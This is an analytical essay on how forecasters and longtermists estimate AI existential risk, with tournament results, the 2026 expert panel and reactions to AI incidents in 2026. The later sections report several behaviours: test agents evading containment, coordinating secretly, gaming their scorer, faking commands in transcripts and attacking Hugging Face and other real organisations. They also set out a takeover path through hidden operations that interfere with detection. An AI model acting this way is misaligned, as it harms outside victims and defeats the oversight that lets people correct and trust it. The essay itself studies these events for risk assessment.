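The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and more contact between participants. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts concerned about AI. Open Philanthropy staff and other effective altruists had recommended the concerned experts. Participants read background material, argued online and met by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. According to the institute, each side could summarise the other's arguments well by the end.

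The two groups still did not agree. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so argument was not the main cause of the fall. Since the disagreement persisted, poor engagement cannot be the whole reason the 2022 debate failed.

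The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or any collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. A large, comfortable population ruled by AI would not count. One reader objected, saying he mostly agreed with the concerned group about extremely bad outcomes but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely.

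Participants then looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

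This average is small partly because the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe about tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. Long theoretical arguments did not change their minds, but they said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would. At least one has since occurred. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model broke out of containment in July 2026 and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. A single escape does not show that a model has all the abilities in the METR question, but it is much closer than another argument would be to the kind of evidence the sceptics said would affect them.

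The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research and whether major powers would go to war, which they thought would speed up investment in AI. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and AI systems that sought power. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's near-term economic effects or from progress in many of its capabilities. Both thought they would learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds. That is sensible if the peers are responding to new evidence, but a group may respond late if its members all wait for one another.

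The two groups' longer-run forecasts were surprisingly close. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and concerned participants 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or reduce human wellbeing to below 4 out of 10. The groups disagreed mainly about timing, with the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future being 2045 and the sceptics' 2450.

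The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group started from the arrival of humans, who wiped out large mammals on most continents. If the sceptics are right about the date, people have centuries to prepare, and much of the safety work can wait for researchers who will understand the technology better. The date matters less to the total stakes, since a catastrophe in 2600 would destroy nearly as much of a billion-year future as one in 2090. But the 30% is weak evidence that the two groups really agree, because a forecast for the next thousand years may reflect little more than ignorance, and humanity could recover from losing half its population.

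### Forecasters who gave higher estimates

Forecasters with good records don't always give low estimates. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, published AI forecasts in 2022, which Future Matters reported. The group gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe through misaligned AI takeover by 2100. It gave a 38% chance of any kind of existential catastrophe from AI if AGI is developed by 2070. It put the chance of AGI within twenty years at 32%.

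Definitions explain only part of the gap with the tournament's estimates. By Greenblatt's ratio, a 25% risk of takeover implies a 6% risk of extinction, which is still 16 times the superforecasters' figure. One forum user commenting on the tournament pointed out that Scott Alexander had named Samotsvety, the forecasting platform Metaculus and possibly Wildeford as forecasters who showed signs of real skill in his annual contests. All three gave higher risks than the typical superforecaster. The user admitted that this was a tiny sample, and that someone with high estimates of his own was more likely to notice the pattern.

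### What the tournament's forecasters got wrong

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The clearest result in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* is that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

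| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Perhaps the experts were more inclined to expect fast progress in any technology, which helped them on AI and hurt them on hydrogen. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters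 were also no more accurate than two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. Karger had half expected this, because the participants who were most worried about AI and those who were least worried had given similar short-run forecasts. If two people both expect a language model to score 60% on a test, the actual score cannot show which of them is right about extinction.

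Suppose that somebody ignores this warning and treats the Olympiad result as a contest between the groups. If they began by trusting both equally, their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was halfway between 0.38% and 3%, or 1.7%. The experts gave the result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so the weight on the experts should rise from 50% to 79%, and the estimate becomes

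0.79 × 3% + 0.21 × 0.38% ≈ 2.4%.

Even relying entirely on the experts would raise the estimate only to 3%, still well below Samotsvety's.

Faster progress also affects the risk directly. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction if AGI arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that, under this assumption, their median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and their median for 2200 was 3%. The AI experts' median for 2100 rose from 2% to 6%. So a superforecaster who has become sure that AGI is coming soon should have roughly quadrupled their estimate, but most of their optimism is about what happens after AGI arrives, which a mathematics contest does not test.

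The errors about AI progress still matter. A correlation within the tournament compares participants with one another, so it cannot reveal a mistake they all share. Many sceptics assumed that the world changes slowly when forecasting both benchmarks and catastrophe. That assumption has failed badly for the benchmarks, and when Benjamin Todd later scored AI forecasts, he found superforecasters among those who had underestimated progress the most. This is a reason to trust the assumption less when it supports a very low probability of catastrophe, although it doesn't establish how much higher the probability should be.

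### The 2026 panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth survey, in May and June 2026, asked about catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios.

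| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

When they assume rapid progress, these experts are about as worried as the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, who gave 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100 without assuming any scenario. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one killed 800 million people.

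Combining the two rows into one overall risk requires a probability for each scenario. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, a 23% chance of rapid progress would give an overall risk of 3.8% by 2100, and a 50% chance would give 6%. The 23% comes from LEAP's first survey, in 2025, and the institute originally reported it as the average expert's probability of rapid progress by 2030. But the forum user Yarrow Bouchard and then titotal pointed out that the survey had instead asked what percentage of panellists would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched what had happened.

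The answers can differ considerably. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 10% to claim it has happened if it hasn't. Her best forecast of the panel's vote is then

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%.

At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question, so the published average probably mixes answers to different questions. The institute corrected its report and defended the design, arguing that votes can be counted, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". This is a fair reason to ask the question, but the 23% still cannot serve as the weight in an estimate of risk.

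The catastrophe question does not have this flaw, because it is about deaths and not the panel's opinion. Its weak point is that the institute describes the outcome both as a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" and as an "AI-related" one. A nuclear war that began after an AI system gave bad advice might fit only the looser description. Some panellists thought AI was becoming so involved in every danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. The median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress was rapid, and about 30% if it was slow.

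Differences in the outcome being forecast also explain why another group of experts sounded far more alarmed that summer. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts, who gave a one in five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions, Axios reported. A disaster that killed eight million people would be a hundredth the size of LEAP's catastrophe, and an AI could gain a dangerous capability without killing anyone.

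The superforecasters on the panel thought smaller disasters were likely. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, while the experts gave 62% and the public 35%. The median expert also gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

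Superforecasters have raised their expectations of AI more than the experts have. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists answered a question about AI's impact by 2040 that had also been asked nine months earlier. They used a ten-point scale on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the superforecasters' median year for it is now 2047, and the experts' is 2050. In 2022, under a different definition of advanced AI, superforecasters expected it 14 years later than the experts did.

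Superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe have risen much less. Robins used a 2026 median of 0.88% for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050, only slightly above the 0.73% from the 2022 tournament. The two groups of superforecasters were not identical, so even this small rise is uncertain. But a small rise fits what superforecasters said after the tournament and their answers on Carlsmith's premises, where they expected powerful AI and serious accidents but thought humanity would probably recover.

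### How far to defer to superforecasters

Robins gave the superforecasters' estimates a weight of 60%. Karger doubts that the truth must lie between their estimates and the experts'. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the dangers weren't real, and some of the most worried experts may have been too busy working on them to join. If so, the real gap between the two groups is wider than the tournament found. Both groups could also be wrong in the same direction, since there is hardly any research on whether people can tell a risk of one in a thousand from a risk of one in a million.

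The superforecasters' main advantage is that nobody selected them for being worried about AI. Their record is mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within about two years, and their record on AI is poor. Their low estimates therefore give longtermists good reason to doubt a figure like 50%, particularly one that rests on a long theoretical argument, but only weak reason to adopt 0.38% as the risk.

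Deferring completely to the forecasters would change some decisions less than people might expect. Greaves and MacAskill's case for AI safety assumes a risk of only 0.1% this century. When the tournament asked participants how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the dangers, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. Several sceptics in the 2023 study said they considered a 1% risk far too high to accept.

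The choice of forecaster matters more to a donor who counts only people alive today. Suppose, as before, that $1 billion of safety work removes a hundredth of the risk of extinction. Saving a life would cost about $420 if the risk is 3%, as the AI experts estimated, and about $3,300 if it is the superforecasters' 0.38%. Both are less than the $4,000 it costs with bed nets, though the second only slightly. If the risk is 0.088%, the estimate from the superforecasters who best predicted everyone else's answers, saving a life would cost about $14,200, and bed nets would be the better choice for this donor.

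## How the progress and behaviour of AI systems changed their outlook

Before 2020, longtermists mostly reasoned about machines that nobody had built. The leading AI systems of the time learned games by trial and error, so people could easily picture a superintelligence as a much better game player, pursuing a goal that no one else valued. Many in AI safety also feared a sudden leap, after which it would be too late to react. Longtermists have since seen language models improve quickly but without such a leap and, in 2026, AI agents attack real organisations without being told to. Some longtermists became more hopeful over these years and others more frightened, often because of the same events.

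### Two readings from before the incidents

Ord, Hutchinson and a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum all took some comfort from how well language models grasp what people want. The contributor, whose rough p(doom) fell from about 5% to about 1%, thought that training on human text had made AI friendlier than anyone might have expected, and wondered what it would have been like if developers had trained it mainly on the *Civilization* strategy games. But training a model to write faulty code can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, and future models may again learn mostly by trial and error.

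The contributor had other reasons for the lower number. AGI seemed to be moving further away, which would give governments more time. Many companies seemed likely to share the revenue, so governments could stop any one of them from releasing something catastrophic. Artists, teachers and others were coming to dislike AI and might support attempts to slow it down. People had also wrongly predicted the end of the world many times. Rivalry between the United States and China and the possibility that humanity gets only one attempt at AGI were reasons for a higher number.

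Lowering the estimated chance of doom from 5% to 1% takes fairly strong evidence. The odds fall from 1:19 to 1:99, so the evidence has to be about five times as likely if humanity is safe as if it is doomed. One reader couldn't see how a list of considerations pointing both ways justified that change, and the contributor, who had spent about half an hour on the post, warned that it might be very wrong. The history of failed prophecies can't explain any of the change, because it was already well known when the estimate was 5%. The idea that AGI was moving further away has not held up either, since forecasters now expect more from AI than they did a year ago.

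The AI safety researcher Chan was gloomier. In *Have we already lost?*, a series of posts from early 2026, Chan asked whether catastrophe had become both likely and beyond the AI safety community's control. Chan concluded that it had not, but that much of what the community had been counting on in 2024 had gone badly.

The AI safety field had hoped that companies would promise to stop development if tests found dangerous abilities, and would keep that promise. Most other companies made weaker promises than Anthropic, and Anthropic later loosened its own. AI was improving so quickly that Chan could not rule out that programming would be almost completely automated by 2028, which threatened any plan that needed longer. The most ambitious research, which aimed to solve large parts of the alignment problem rigorously, had not produced major results. Chan estimated that Anthropic now employed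 most of the field's talent, so if the company was wrong about something important, much of the field might be too. The American government was also openly hostile to AI safety.

Chan also found reasons for hope. Government safety institutes and company safety teams had mostly survived. American voters distrusted AI, though more because of jobs and electricity than extinction. Even the speed of progress had the advantage of making the dangers visible, and people tend to be more reasonable about concrete problems than abstract ones. Anthropic, for example, had kept its Mythos model from the public because it could exploit security weaknesses in software.

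Chan's most important reason for hope was that improvised methods of alignment had kept working for longer than some people expected. Models were bad at acting covertly, and the reasoning they wrote down before answering was still fairly honest, so people could monitor it. Nobody had seen a model deliberately sabotage a laboratory's work. But models were getting better at recognising when they were being tested. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its behaviour is poor evidence of what it will do elsewhere. Chan thought it plausible that many test results still carried over to real use.

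One reader doubted that the lack of scheming was good news. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI takes over within a few years, the models don't scheme systematically until they are more capable than those Chan described. The good behaviour of the models Chan described therefore fits the pessimistic story about as well as the optimistic one. The reader thought that earlier scheming might have been better, because Anthropic could then have published the evidence and made a stronger case for slowing down.

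### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced for the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

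The attack began with 198 of the 898 test tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they got their answers, and they spent days looking for ways to fool it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scoring worked. The program did not check how they got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

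Other agents later gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems, which finally set off an alarm on 19 July. The agents had taken a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that the immediate consequences were limited. Observers nevertheless called the incident the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about.

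Other organisations then found incidents of their own. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which its model Claude had intruded on real organisations. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a setup error had given it access. Since each test had a fictional setting, such as an attack on a made-up company, Claude may have mistaken its real targets for part of the exercise.

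The UK AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during a routine test on 28 July. Agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that this time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no harm. Its technical report, which the programmer Willison quotes, does not establish how far the model recognised that its targets were real.

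These two cases add to the worry about models that recognise tests, because a model could also mistake a real situation for a test. It could then do harm while acting as if nothing were at stake. The harm would be just as bad for the victims even though the model had not plotted to cause it.

In September Reuters reported that outside researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a German wiki for programmers. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* dates this activity to May and June, before the attack on Hugging Face, and describes OpenAI agents sharing answers and ways round their restrictions. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, criticised OpenAI for not disclosing the activity. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that it was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and would not have belonged in a report on it.

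### What the agents were trying to do

The attack on Hugging Face weakens the hope that models will behave well because they understand people. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." It understood that its instructions did not cover an attack on another company. It paused, but another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. OpenAI cites this as an example of how agents could lead one another into misbehaviour. An AI like this is unlikely to ruin the world by misunderstanding what people want, as in some older thought experiments, but it may understand what they want and do something else.

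OpenAI's account of the causes also supports Carlsmith's warning that developers don't directly choose their systems' goals. OpenAI found that agents in one training run, which contributed to the main model, increasingly tried to probe their surroundings and find ways to cheat. Training then rewarded this behaviour, which may have made the attack more likely.

The agents also collected passwords and access to other systems, because these helped them or might help the group later. This is evidence that capable agents seek power as a means to other ends. It does not come close to showing that they would go on to disempower humanity, which is the stronger claim that Thorstad questions. These agents were trying to pass a test. On 12 July most of them, including the ones coordinating the work, stopped at once, and nobody knows why.

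Investigators found that in more than 7% of the transcripts they studied, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. The examples were small trials that a reader could easily spot. Greenblatt reports that the agents were trying to deceive the scoring program and "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", which counts against the idea that the models were already scheming to take over. But a person reviewing an agent's work might read the same transcript, so an agent that learns to falsify transcripts for a program has learned most of what it would need to mislead the person.

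Some agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart gave up their own chance of success to get information for the others. This casts doubt on plans that rely on AI systems to catch one another misbehaving. Aschenbrenner, for instance, had expected other AI systems to help people correct failures. However, a system trained specifically to monitor others might behave differently.

One of the three investigators thought the incident was more than halfway from the simple cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She also thought that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. In her view, the operation could then draw in newer models, interfere with the systems meant to detect it, and gradually gain control of the company as staff handed over more of their work. One reader listed ways AI might seize power,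 such as advanced nanotechnology or a robot uprising, and doubted that most would be available so soon. Another pointed out that the six months applied only to the first step, keeping a hidden operation running.

"More than halfway" is a judgement about how far the agents' behaviour had changed and doesn't measure how much is left before a takeover. The later steps depend on companies, governments and armies trusting compromised systems, which people could still refuse to do. The prediction about hidden operations is more useful because it has a date. If the best agents still can't run such an operation by the spring of 2027, her account of how fast the danger is growing will look too pessimistic.

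The evidence comes from unusual conditions. OpenAI had asked the models to hack, relaxed their safeguards, and given them many tasks they could not do. The investigators saw about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the quality of its safeguards. Nobody can tell from this evidence how often such models would misbehave in ordinary use. But companies will keep testing models for dangerous abilities, so these conditions will recur with more capable models.

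These events only partly supported Chan's reasons for hope. The agents did not set out to sabotage OpenAI, but they overloaded a shared service until it failed and worked hard to corrupt their own test results. Their written reasoning was as revealing as Chan had hoped, and investigators used it to reconstruct what hundreds of agents were trying to do, but only after the attack was over.

### Whether warnings lead to action

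The incidents favour Garfinkel's expectation that small failures would come before large ones and give people a chance to react.

In the week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the means to deliberately slow AI development. According to *AI #179 Part 2*, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act to deal with models that escape their developers' control. Other members announced a bill to ban superintelligence, and a Republican senator opened an investigation into OpenAI. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold. By mid-September, half of Americans in one poll were concerned that AI would end the human race.

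None of this shows that the danger has fallen. 80,000 Hours' list of events up to mid-September includes letters, bills and an industry pledge without binding commitments, but no new law. OpenAI also missed a warning. One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. They repaired the affected system and restarted the tests, and within days the agents had built another message board.

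The incidents give mixed evidence about racing. OpenAI's pause shows that a company can hold back at least for a while, and in September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that AI companies needed to slow down. But in their letter, the employees asked the government to make slowing down possible, which suggests they did not trust competing companies to manage it alone. Anthropic had already weakened the promise that was supposed to make it stop.

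Warnings may also become harder to see. The investigator who called the incident more than halfway to takeover thought it might be the last clear warning, because these agents made little effort to hide from people and later ones might hide better. If she is right, a year without known incidents after 2026 could mean either that safeguards have improved or that agents have become better at avoiding notice. Outside investigations would help show which, but the only one so far lasted six days.

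*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the attack changed its author's mind. The author, who works for an organisation focused on AI safety, had put p(doom) at 5–15% and had privately laughed at the idea that an AI might break out during a laboratory test. After the attack, the author came to expect a serious loss of control unless society changes course. The author also thinks society will more likely than not change course, which puts the overall risk below 50%, and expects the cities and people of today to be around in fifty years.

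The author admits that the old estimate was mostly gut feeling, and says that the vividness of the attack removed a protective doubt. That doubt came partly from the feeling that nothing like this had ever happened, so it made sense to drop it once something had. But a vivid event can push an estimate too far, and the post gives no new number for readers to check.

### Who was right about AI

In 2015 a journalist was surprised by how much he heard about AI at an effective altruism conference. He wrote that speculation about a technology that didn't exist might be distracting the movement from the world's poorest people and from animals. Eleven years later he said it was extremely obvious that he had been wrong. He had assumed that if AI was going to matter so much, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already have been preparing for it. He now thinks those institutions are worse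 at prediction than he had believed, and he has much more trust in the small community that took AI seriously before those institutions did.

More recent forecasts support him on the speed of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
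| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
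| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about AI's abilities than most forecasters, but he still greatly underestimated them in mathematics and programming. Leaders of AI companies did better. Their predictions for the next six months were fairly accurate if allowed six to 18 months to come true. *AI 2027*, which many considered extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts, since progress has been 70–90% as fast as in its scenario.

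These misses are related. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, so a single wrong guess explains many of his errors. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect on employment or the size of the economy by now.

Someone can be right about AI progress and still be wrong about catastrophe. Kokotajlo, who helped to write *AI 2027*, put the risk at 65% when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. Barnett also expects extremely capable AI but thinks it is very unlikely to cause extinction. An AI that solves a famous problem in mathematics fits both views equally well. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to how worried they were. Progress should raise the risk estimates of people whose optimism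 depended on AGI being far away. It leaves everyone else with less time but doesn't show whether AI will be misaligned.

Predictions about how AI would behave bear more directly on the question of catastrophe, and longtermists have a mixed record on them. They said that capable systems would find unintended ways to reach their goals, gather resources and escape their developers' control, and in 2026 some did. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander recalls critics who once said that AI would be dangerous only if somebody could "magically" get billions of dollars of computing power or scale it up a thousand times. Companies then did such things by ordinary means. But many longtermists had also expected a sudden leap and an AI that could not grasp what humans meant, and they were wrong about both. The journalist thought he should have been open in 2015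 to the possibility that AI would matter enormously. He did not say he should have adopted longtermists' views of the danger, since they disagreed among themselves then and still do.

A reader who had long been sceptical of AI safety told the journalist that such scepticism was still fair, because he saw little evidence that its supporters had made anyone safer. He argued that companies that want to sell reliable products would have done much of the same research anyway, and that films had spread the fear of AI decades earlier. A second reader, who had once thought a forecast of AGI by 2047 ludicrously optimistic, conceded that the AI safety community had been right about progress, but said its effect on the risk was a different debate. A defender of the community pointed to the government safety institutes, independent testers such as METR, and training programmes that effective altruists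 had helped to build and staff. He added that nobody could have prevented an AI disaster, because AI had not yet been capable of causing one.

Another reader suggested, more damagingly, that people worried about AI had helped to bring DeepMind's founders together, encouraged the creation of OpenAI, and first got some of the industry's leaders interested in the subject. If this is right, longtermists foresaw the race to build advanced AI partly because they helped to start it, but the reader had not studied the history closely enough to judge.
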